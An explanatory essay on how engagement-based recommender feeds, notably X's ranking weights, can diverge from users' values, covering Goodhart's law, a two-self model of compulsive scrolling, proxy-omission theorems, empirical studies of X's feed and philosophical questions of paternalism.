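# Value misspecification and paternalism in AI systems that optimise user engagement

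## Engagement, misspecified values and paternalism explained

Social media feeds, video sites, search engines and chatbots choose what to show people. Many choose by engagement, which means users' recorded behaviour on a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, which might be staying in touch with friends, following the news or having a laugh before bed.

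Value misspecification means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers or users value. A common worry is that a feed optimised for engagement will keep someone scrolling for an extra hour they later wish they had spent asleep. The obvious remedy is to optimise for something better than engagement, but someone must then decide what is better for the user. Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good, and philosophers debated it long before feeds existed.

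### How a feed is built

The software that chooses the posts is a recommender system. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides its work into four stages. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly and roughly narrows the remaining posts, which can number in the billions, to perhaps a few hundred. Ranking scores these candidates and sorts them by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, for instance so that one busy account does not fill the screen. On X, the candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search of the whole site for posts like those the user has engaged with before.

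Engagement enters at the ranking stage, where a machine-learned model estimates the chance that a user will take each of several actions on a post. X's model covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying, lingering on the post, following its author and reporting it, according to the description published with its code (X, 2026). Such models base their estimates mostly on how people with similar records responded to similar posts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions for any single post are weak. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over one in twenty.

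The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

The outcome is an engagement-based feed, a list of posts ordered by how likely the user is to engage with each. The order depends a good deal on the weights given to different kinds of engagement. In an invented example, post A, a photo of a friend's dog, has a 10% chance of a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B, a jibe about the neighbours' parking, has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts *w*, A scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and B scores 0.04 + 0.05*w*, so B ranks above A when *w* is above 1.5.

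| Weight of a reply (like = 1) | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.090 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.115 | tie |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.540 | B |

The user and the posts are the same in every row. The ratio in the last row comes from X's feed. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) reported that X released the feed's working weights on 13 August 2026. Social Media Today lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Predicted complaints count heavily against a post, with a report weighted at −234. On the table's scale that is −468, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user reports post B would lower its score from 0.540 to 0.072 and put the dog post back on top.

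These weights go out of date quickly. In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, but Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, pointed out that the code did not include the weights because the company adjusted them too often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of X's code from December 2026, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a penalty of −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. A post's score also does not translate directly into reach. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because each reader's response affects who sees a post next.

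Companies use experiments to set the weights and much else about a feed. They give a change to a random sample of users and compare them with a control group. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that the tests behind a launch decision typically run for one or two weeks and count such things as clicks and posts viewed. Teams may also have targets over six to twelve months, measured against users who never received the changes, and these sit below company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue. The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can therefore refer to its ranking formula, its launch tests or its business targets, which may conflict.

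The method works by the companies' own measure. Starting in 2016, Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

### How engagement and value come apart

Whether such a feed is misspecified depends on whose values set the standard. A company may care about advertising revenue, happy users who come back, and perhaps civic aims. Narayanan observes that these goals give little help in deciding which post to show one person at one moment, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post within seconds. Time spent may be a good proxy for the values of a company that wants only advertising revenue, but a poor one for those of the person scrolling. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, stresses that this can happen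 without any malfunction, because the systems predict behaviour, as their makers intended, and people care about other things besides how they behave on an app.

Saying that an objective is misspecified is also a weaker claim than saying that it harms users, because an objective can miss much of what people value and still leave them better off than having no feed would. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the usual metrics correlate only weakly with what users care about. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

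The proxy can fail in four ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

People's behaviour does not always show what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person does, from stated preference, which is what the person says when asked. Recommender systems rely mainly on revealed preference, and on its quickest forms. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs-up and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more watches. But swiping takes no thought. In Narayanan's example, a viewer flicks past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not fit the stereotype of one, then dwells on an angry video and regrets it later. Even more considered signals can be ambiguous, since people comment both on posts they like and on posts they detest. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg,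 wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of X, found that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

Surveying users also has drawbacks. Few users see a survey about any given post, so the platform must predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Behaviour may also be better evidence than survey answers, because answering a survey takes almost no effort, while spending an evening on a platform means giving up other uses of that time. Moehring and colleagues favour signals that take effort or reflection, such as a bookmark, a long comment or a changed setting.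 They acknowledge that these can mislead too, because some long comments are impulsive rants.

A proxy can also leave out things that people value. Even if every click were a considered choice, the log would contain nothing about the sleep a user lost or the person a popular post mocked. Experiments have similar gaps. Few run for as long as six months, so if people stop using an app after that time because it never did them any lasting good, the company can hardly tell which of its many changes was responsible. Facebook did test notifications over a year, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it. Even a test lasting several years would miss damage to public life, because the control group lives in the same society as everyone else.

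Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the reason is statistical. A post's proxy score can be written as *U* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is an error. The errors average out across posts picked at random, but a ranking picks the highest *U* among many candidates, which can come from a high *V* or a high *E*. If value and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the top post's lead in score over the average post is error. In that case, searching through more candidates still finds better posts, though not as much better as their scores suggest. If error is prone to extremes and true value is not, the very top scores come almost entirely from error, and the posts with those scores are worth little more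 than the average post.

The rest comes from people adapting what they post. When YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, clickbait thumbnails were widespread, and in 2012 it switched to ranking by watch time. In 2019 an analyst at Facebook found that people abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mostly reposted copied material that had high engagement. X seems to have had the same problem with replies. Mick interprets its latest code as denying reply points to posts designed to attract replies, but the public version is missing one switch, so the rule may not be active.

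Facebook staff also surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Among posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two percent, the good share was lower than average and the bad share was higher. This fits Goodhart's law but does not isolate the effect of the ranking formula, since a post's reach also depends on who chooses to pass it on.

Finally, the system can change the people it measures. Lerman draws this as a loop in which people's behaviour becomes training data for the algorithm, which selects what they see and so affects what they do next. When this loop changes what a person wants, the result is called a preference shift. One experiment on X, which Nature Asia (2026) summarised, found that the algorithmic feed changed users' policy priorities. A system can therefore raise its score either by finding posts that suit the user or by changing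 the user to suit the available posts, and the scoring formula does not distinguish between the two. Preference shifts also make "what the user wants" an unstable standard for judging the system, because it may differ before and after the feed has influenced the user.

### Paternalism and a person's good

To fix the objective, a designer needs some idea of what is good for a person. Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, though they often count only informed desires. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A hedonist can approve of an evening of funny videos that an objective-list theorist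 considers a waste, while a desire theorist would ask whether the viewer meant to spend the evening that way.

Paternalism is acting on an idea of what is good for someone without that person's agreement. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, it is done without the person's consent, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or in some way promote the person's interests, values or good.

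All three conditions need some care when applied to ranking posts. If interference means only force or threats, ranking a post four-hundredth doesn't interfere with anyone, because nobody is forbidden to read it. But Dworkin also counts lying and withholding information that a person has a right to, and *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper, takes the condition broadly enough to cover interference with someone's decision-making. On that reading, a ranking that buries something the user would have wanted to consider could qualify. Dworkin also notes that lacking someone's consent is different from meeting a refusal, since the person may be unaware of what is going on. Most people are unaware of the weights used to rank their feed. The word "only" makes the motive condition strict, and Dworkin asks whether it is too strict, given that people often act for several reasons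 at once.

Paternalists disagree about when it is permissible to interfere with someone's choices. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because they share no language. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist holds that it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knows. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the soft view as holding that interference can be justifiable only if the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. In a feed, soft paternalism could support hiding a fraudulent investment offer from someone who thinks it is real. Hiding celebrity gossip from a reader who knows what it is and wants it would be hard paternalism.

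A system that maximises only engagement is not paternalistic. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, describes paternalism as the use of coercive means for a benevolent end, and such a system has no benevolent end. It may manipulate, bore or delight its users, but it does not override them for their own good. Its builders can even present it as respect for users. Narayanan imagines proposing to a Facebook engineer that posts about work should rank higher during working hours. The engineer replies, in effect, that this is not for the company to decide. Perhaps people want to goof off at work, and if they would rather see the career posts, the algorithm will find that out on its own. This is a fair answer to a meddling designer, but it relies on the disputed assumption that people's behaviour accurately reflects what they want.

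Correcting the proxy for the user's benefit can be paternalistic, to a degree that depends on the correction. A user who mutes a word or picks a different feed has consented to the change. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms pursue "long-term user value", meaning outcomes in line with the user's own deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Vendrov and Nixon propose aiming at what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to think. Both proposals keep the user's values as the standard, but somebody else has to work out what those values imply, and the user has not agreed to the result. Using quality scores from paid raters is more paternalistic, because the user may not share the raters' standard at all. Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" when the purpose is to give people better beliefs.

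Whether demoting content is paternalistic depends partly on the company's motive. Most platforms already give weight to some measure of quality, and participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that many such measures keep users coming back in the long run. By Dworkin's definition, a company that demotes clickbait to retain users is not acting paternalistically, but it would be if it made the same change purely out of concern for its users and without asking them. Demoting a post to protect the people it attacks is not paternalistic either, because it is done for their good rather than for the good of the users who would have seen it.

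A feed that corrects nothing is still not neutral, because posts must appear in some order, and newest-first favours whoever posts most often. Defenders of "nudges" likewise argue that choices in general must be presented in some way. Yet correction has a drawback even when it succeeds, if Dworkin is right that making one's own decisions may itself be part of a person's good. The corrected objective is also a proxy and can fail in the same ways as the old one. Vendrov and Nixon suggest a system that filters out text likely to make the user angry, if the user wants that. They also recognise that it might remove anger about a genocide or about the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

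## A model user who clicks on what they later regret

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a small mathematical model of the gap between what people do on a platform and what they want from it. They begin with a party at which a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want a refill, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill.

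Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users happy, regardless of advertising revenue, but can observe only how much they consume. They chose this favourable assumption about the company's motives to show that things can go wrong even when the company isn't greedy.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

The user in the model goes through posts or videos one at a time and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and knows that there are other things to do. (The paper labels them "system 1" and "system 2", terms familiar from psychology, but does not depend on the psychological theory behind them.) Three numbers describe the content:

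- Value, *v*, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span, *s*, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness, *m*, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, the way one chip makes people reach for the next.

The time an item takes could have gone to something else, and that alternative is worth 1.

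After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self takes over and leaves if it has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do once inside.

A session therefore has two stretches. During the first, the reflective self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − *s*) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of *v* − 1. During the second, the reflective self has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This lasts *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average, and each of them costs the user 1, because the user gets nothing from the item and loses the time. Adding the two stretches together gives the average session:

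$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-s} + \frac{m}{1-m} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \frac{v-1}{1-s} - \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away, so the length and the utility are both zero. Otherwise, moreishness increases the length by the same amount that it reduces the utility.

Suppose *v* is 3 and *s* is 0.5, so the user wants two items per session and gains 2 from each. The platform then tries content that is more moreish but has the same value and span.

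| Moreishness | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, sessions become two and a half times as long while the user loses three quarters of the benefit. The platform measures only session length, so each increase in moreishness looks like an improvement until it passes 0.8 and the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever only moreishness varies, and that the content that maximises engagement then leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, the same as never opening the app. They compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

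Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the content had a span of 0.8 and no moreishness, the average session would again be five items long, but its utility would be 10 instead of 1. The platform cannot tell from session lengths which of these two feeds it is running.

Some moreishness can benefit the user, because content that grips the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable for the reflective self. If each item's value is 3 + *m*, where *m* is its moreishness, the user's utility rises from 4 to about 4.2 as *m* goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls, reaching zero at about 0.85.

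Engagement can be a misleading measure of utility even when the user has no impulsive self. Raghavan (2022), in a short summary also called *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describes someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would answer the question, while a series of confusing ones would keep the person watching longer but serve them less well. In the model, a single video worth 6 gives a session of one item and a utility of 5. A run of muddled videos worth 2 each, with a span of 0.75, gives a session of four items and a utility of 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

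### Telling enjoyment from compulsion

Session length cannot show which kind of feed a platform has, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could use surveys to check whether people who stay longer are more satisfied. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer whenever moreishness exceeds span. With the numbers in the table's third row, average utility is 2.0 for sessions of one item and 2.2 for sessions of two or three, but negative for nine or more. A company that found this pattern could infer that its content was valuable but hard to stop consuming.

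The company could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they do spend. Someone who wants two items and watches five has a moreishness of 0.75, because the gap of three equals *m*/(1 − *m*). The gap works better as a diagnosis than as a target, because people who have quit have no regretted time, so a company could reduce the figure to zero by driving everyone away.

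Session length alone does not capture some of the signs. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, compulsion is a likely explanation, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. It is also a bad sign if many users leave right after a reminder to take a break, or if more and more users turn such reminders on. Autoplay can help compare kinds of content. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

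All of these inferences require psychological assumptions, such as that a break returns control to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot supply these assumptions. A user may leave at a break simply because the reminder was annoying.

### When the measure leaves something out

In the two-self model, the platform misreads behaviour. A proxy can also fail by omitting part of what people value, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission does harm. The paper compares such a proxy to King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, which overlooked his need to eat. Its theorem concerns any machine that pursues an objective someone has given it, and the paper illustrates it with content recommendation. A designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and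 the community's well-being, but includes only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two of the four the designer picks.

The theorem assumes that a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The proxy counts some of the attributes and leaves out at least one, and the machine keeps raising the proxy score towards the highest level it can reach. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts, and score higher.

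Suppose a feed shows 100 posts a day, of which *q* are thoughtful and *c* are catchy, so *q* + *c* = 100. People like both kinds, and the total value is √*q* + √*c*, so each extra post of a kind adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the catchy posts.

| Thoughtful / catchy posts | Proxy (√*c*) | Value (√*q* + √*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 10 / 90 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
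| 0 / 100 | 10 | 10 |

A feed that starts at 50/50 moves to 0/100, which raises the proxy from 7.1 to 10 but lowers the value from 14.1 to 10. A feed that starts at 90/10 gets better before it gets worse, so optimising the same proxy would have helped people if the machine had stopped partway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for highly capable AI systems. Under the paper's conditions, a system that is capable enough brings about a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed, flawed objective, whereas limiting its capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

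Value falls only from 14.1 to 10 in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger theorem, in which value can fall below any given level, but it requires two more conditions. Changing the world a lot in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. The feed cannot show fewer than zero thoughtful posts, so its value never drops below 10. The loss also depends on how much people need what the proxy omits. If the value were √*q* × √*c*, each kind of post would be worthless without the other, and the same move from 50/50 to 0/100 would reduce the value from 50 to 0.

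A proxy can also be flawed without omitting anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes this objection to the theorem to Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), then studies proxies that count every attribute but trade them off wrongly. In the feed example, a score of *q* + 2*c* rewards both kinds of post but is highest at 0/100, the same mix produced by the proxy that ignored thoughtful posts. A score of √*q* + 3√*c* does less damage because it is highest at 10/90.

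Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is general when the possibilities are bounded. For any state in which one attribute can grow only at another's expense, some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead to that state, or arbitrarily close to it, however little people like the outcome. The proof does not show how likely designers are to choose such a proxy. Still, it means that a company cannot fix its feed just by adding a quality score to the formula, because the score also needs the right weight.

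Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. If the feed starts with 40 posts of each kind and 20 empty places, the machine may fill the empty places with catchy posts but must keep all 40 thoughtful ones, and the value rises from 12.6 to 14.1. This is easy with two kinds of post but much harder when the machine must leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

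The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always counts whatever would currently do people the most good for the resources used. At 90/10 the proxy counts catchy posts, and at 50/50 the designer stops favouring them. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. Under the model's assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

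Companies do revise their proxies, but a company with no record of its users' lost sleep does not know which way to revise. It is in a weaker position than the designer in the theorem, who can see the current state of the world and knows what people value, but cannot write all of it into the objective at once.

### Which self should decide

In the two-self model, staying longer makes the user worse off only because Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's "actual" ones, a perspective they openly say they have adopted. Their measure of utility excludes the impulsive self's enjoyment. If it instead counted the enjoyment of each video as worth half as much as the other things the user could have done, the three extra videos in the table's third row would reduce the user's utility by 1.5 instead of 3. If the enjoyment were worth more than the alternative,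 the longer session would be better.

A hedonist has good reason to count the pleasure of a click the user later regrets, whether the impulsive or the reflective self enjoys it. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires will tend to side with the reflective self, which considers the whole session and what else the user could be doing, while the impulsive self considers one item. But reflective preferences are not always wise. Someone who tells a survey that they want more documentaries may be reporting what they think a serious person would watch, and may have a happier evening with comedies. Evidence from X shows that stated and revealed preferences differ in practice, but not which of them is the better guide.

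Someone who thinks the impulsive self's preferences should count can still object to engagement as a measure. Lerman argues that behavioural records disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions, especially where people get through a lot of content. If so, a feed trained on these records gives most of the weight to the impulsive self's preferences, which is hard to defend unless the reflective self's preferences deserve almost none.

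A person's considered preferences may also change from one hour to the next. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes someone who plays calm music while working and would find a favourite singer distracting, but who wants to hear that singer when relaxing later. Both preferences are considered, yet a playlist based on a survey filled in at work would suit the evening poorly.

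The question of authority also affects how a paternalistic correction can be defended. Suppose a company detects compulsive use and quietly removes the most moreish posts. A soft paternalist could defend the company if the extra scrolling was not substantially voluntary. In the model it is not, because the user goes on to the next post before the reflective self can influence the choice. Real people usually have more control. Many notice that it is late, know that they will be tired in the morning, and watch another video anyway. Stopping them for their own good looks more like hard paternalism.

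### Leaving the feed or training it

The user in the model already has one defence, since their reflective self can refuse to open the app. This limits the harm, because a user who correctly predicts their own behaviour is never worse off, on average, than they would be without the feed. The losses in the table are relative to a less moreish feed. The company also has a reason to care about moreishness, because users can leave. Users with better things to do will quit sooner, so a company that counts its visitors gets some warning before everyone goes.

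The defence fails if users misjudge themselves. Someone who believes that moreishness is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects a benefit of 3 from opening the app, but watches eleven items on average and ends up 5 worse off. A few such evenings might correct the mistake if the feed does not change in the meantime. People also come across content without choosing to visit the platform, for instance when another site embeds a video. Quitting does not protect anyone else, and if a proxy omits the well-being of a community, someone who deletes their account still lives among the people who use the feed.

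Instead of leaving, a user can try to train the algorithm by ignoring what they do not want to see more of. In Shirali's model of this strategy, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises engagement, given how each type of user behaves. Suppose that tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes and better ones for five. If the user accepts both kinds every time, the tempting ones produce more engagement. To make the better videos produce more, the user has to accept the tempting ones less than half the time, and loses whatever value each refused video would have had.

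The price is highest where so many other users like the tempting videos that the algorithm recommends them by default. Refusing then pays off only for a user who looks far enough ahead. If a better video is worth $r_b$ to the user and a tempting one is worth $r_a$, the number of future recommendations that the user must take into account is more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

With values of 10 and 8, the user has to look more than five recommendations ahead. With values of 10 and 9, the user has to look more than ten ahead, because each improvement is worth less. Users with shorter horizons accept everything, so their behaviour serves the algorithm's objective.

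In Shirali's model, users know how rewarding each kind of content will be, and the algorithm knows the users' strategies. Real users have to find out both what they like and how the system responds, so their burden could well be heavier. Users' tastes in the model also stay fixed during a session, although a real feed may change what people want.

Training becomes easier if the platform adds a button that takes a little effort to press, because users can then signal their dislike without turning down as many of the tempting videos. With values of 10 and 8, and an effort equal to a loss of 1 for the user, the horizon needed falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. X's "not interested" button provides roughly this kind of signal. In Shirali's model, however, a user who looks only two recommendations ahead would not press such a button.

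## X's feed and what its users say they want

Two research teams have compared X's feed with what its users say they want, much as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, but without the company's help. One team asked users about individual posts, and the other asked about their values in life.

### Ten posts from each feed

The computer scientist Smitha Milli and five colleagues published the first study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in 2025. They collected the data in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. Each of the 806 American participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their engagement-based feed and covered the screen while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed.

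Participants then rated all of these posts, with the two feeds mixed in random order. For each post, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they judged whether its author was hostile to the other side and reported how they felt about each side after reading it.

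The question about what users want matters because the two feeds could differ simply because the algorithm selects posts that users prefer. Someone may follow a columnist for the angry posts and put up with the ones about gardening, since Twitter offers no way to follow only the angry ones. An algorithm that promoted the angry posts would then be selecting what the user would have chosen by hand.

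| Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The differences are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Psychologists often treat 0.2 as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one. Political posts in the engagement-based feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both 0.24). They left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

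Across all posts, users wanted the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the newest posts. Among political posts, they wanted the newest ones more than the algorithm's choices. Presumably, they liked the algorithm's choices of other posts, such as jokes, sport and friends' news, enough to outweigh this.

People spend more time on Twitter with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. When asked, though, they rate the two about equally overall and prefer the chronological feed for politics. This is a narrower complaint than the common one that people hate their feeds.

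Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test whether their feeds bring people back, and that good moods do. But readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness (0.12). The algorithm seems to have picked posts that provoked emotion, whether good or bad.

The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Rating twenty posts in a row also differs from scrolling. The algorithm affects the chronological feed too, by influencing whom people follow and what authors write. This makes the two feeds more alike, so comparing them may understate the algorithm's effects.

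### Values and replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users how much each of 19 basic values mattered to them. The values came from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include caring, tradition, personal security, achievement and pleasure. The sample was matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected the participants' "For You" feeds, which X ranks by engagement, and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed.

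The researchers first estimated how the values in a post from a followed account affected its chance of appearing in the For You feed. That chance rose most for posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and fell for posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

They then compared this order of values with each user's own, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.302 on average, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The algorithm's promotion of posts scored −0.150, which means that it tended to favour values that users ranked lower. The figure was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered second study, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.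 The gap between the parties therefore seems better supported than the claim that the feed works against everyone's values. Users partly perceived this gap, as Republicans thought that the feed mildly favoured their values and Democrats thought it close to neutral.

These correlations are weak, and the promotion figures appear to come from a single estimate for the whole sample. If so, they measure how far a user's values conflict with the feed's general leaning, much more than what the feed promotes to that user in particular. The party gap could then arise simply because X promotes tradition and security to everyone and Democrats rank these values lower.

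It is odd that an algorithm trained on people's behaviour would promote what they care less about. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues compared participants' own values with those in the posts they liked, reposted or replied to in the 24 hours after the feeds were saved.

| Fit with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the feed promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
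| Posts the user likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. Replies showed almost no such pattern, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but in the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If a user's 1,000 interactions consisted of 68 replies and 932 likes, and the model predicted these rates correctly, replies would supply about two thirds of the points that posts earn from the two actions.

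From this, Epstein and colleagues derive a feedback loop:

1. A user who mostly follows like-minded accounts comes across a post that offends them and writes an angry reply.
2. The system records a reply, which counts as engagement whether it is angry or friendly.
3. The model raises its estimate of the chance that this user will reply to similar posts.
4. The heavy weight on replies lifts such posts up the feed.
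5. The user sees more of them and argues with some, and the estimate rises again.

In a hypothetical example, a model estimates that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a stranger's political jibe, the estimates are 0% for a like and 0.5% for a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.37 and the jibe 0.135. After the user argues under a few such jibes, the model's estimate of the chance of a reply rises to 4%. The jibe then scores 1.08 and ranks above the photo, although the user enjoys it no more than before.

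Each step is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues did not observe the loop. Their behavioural data consist of 961 interactions by 149 people, so 6.8% comes to about 65 replies, split between the parties. The weight of 27 dates from 2023 and may have been different in autumn 2024. The team says the mechanism still needs a causal test. In a Fast Company Middle East article for general readers, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, they went further and called the weight on replies "the smoking gun".

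Another explanation for the party gap is that X may have more right-wing content, as Epstein told 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Democrats may therefore have more to argue with even before the algorithm ranks any posts. The data also fit this explanation, since the posts that drew the most engagement across the site matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

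### X's reply predictor

Only X can run the cleanest test, which would be to change the weight on replies for a random half of users. The closest available evidence is a response to the study in August 2026 from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He wrote that the algorithm no longer favoured replies in the way the researchers described, but he largely confirmed their diagnosis. He said the "largest contributor of seeing ragebait" (content that makes people angry enough to respond) "was the reply predictor", and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more ragebait. In July, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

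Bier could see data that outsiders cannot, and he had little reason to invent a flaw in a product he had run, so his account of the cause deserves substantial weight. He offered no figures to support his account of the fix, so it deserves less.

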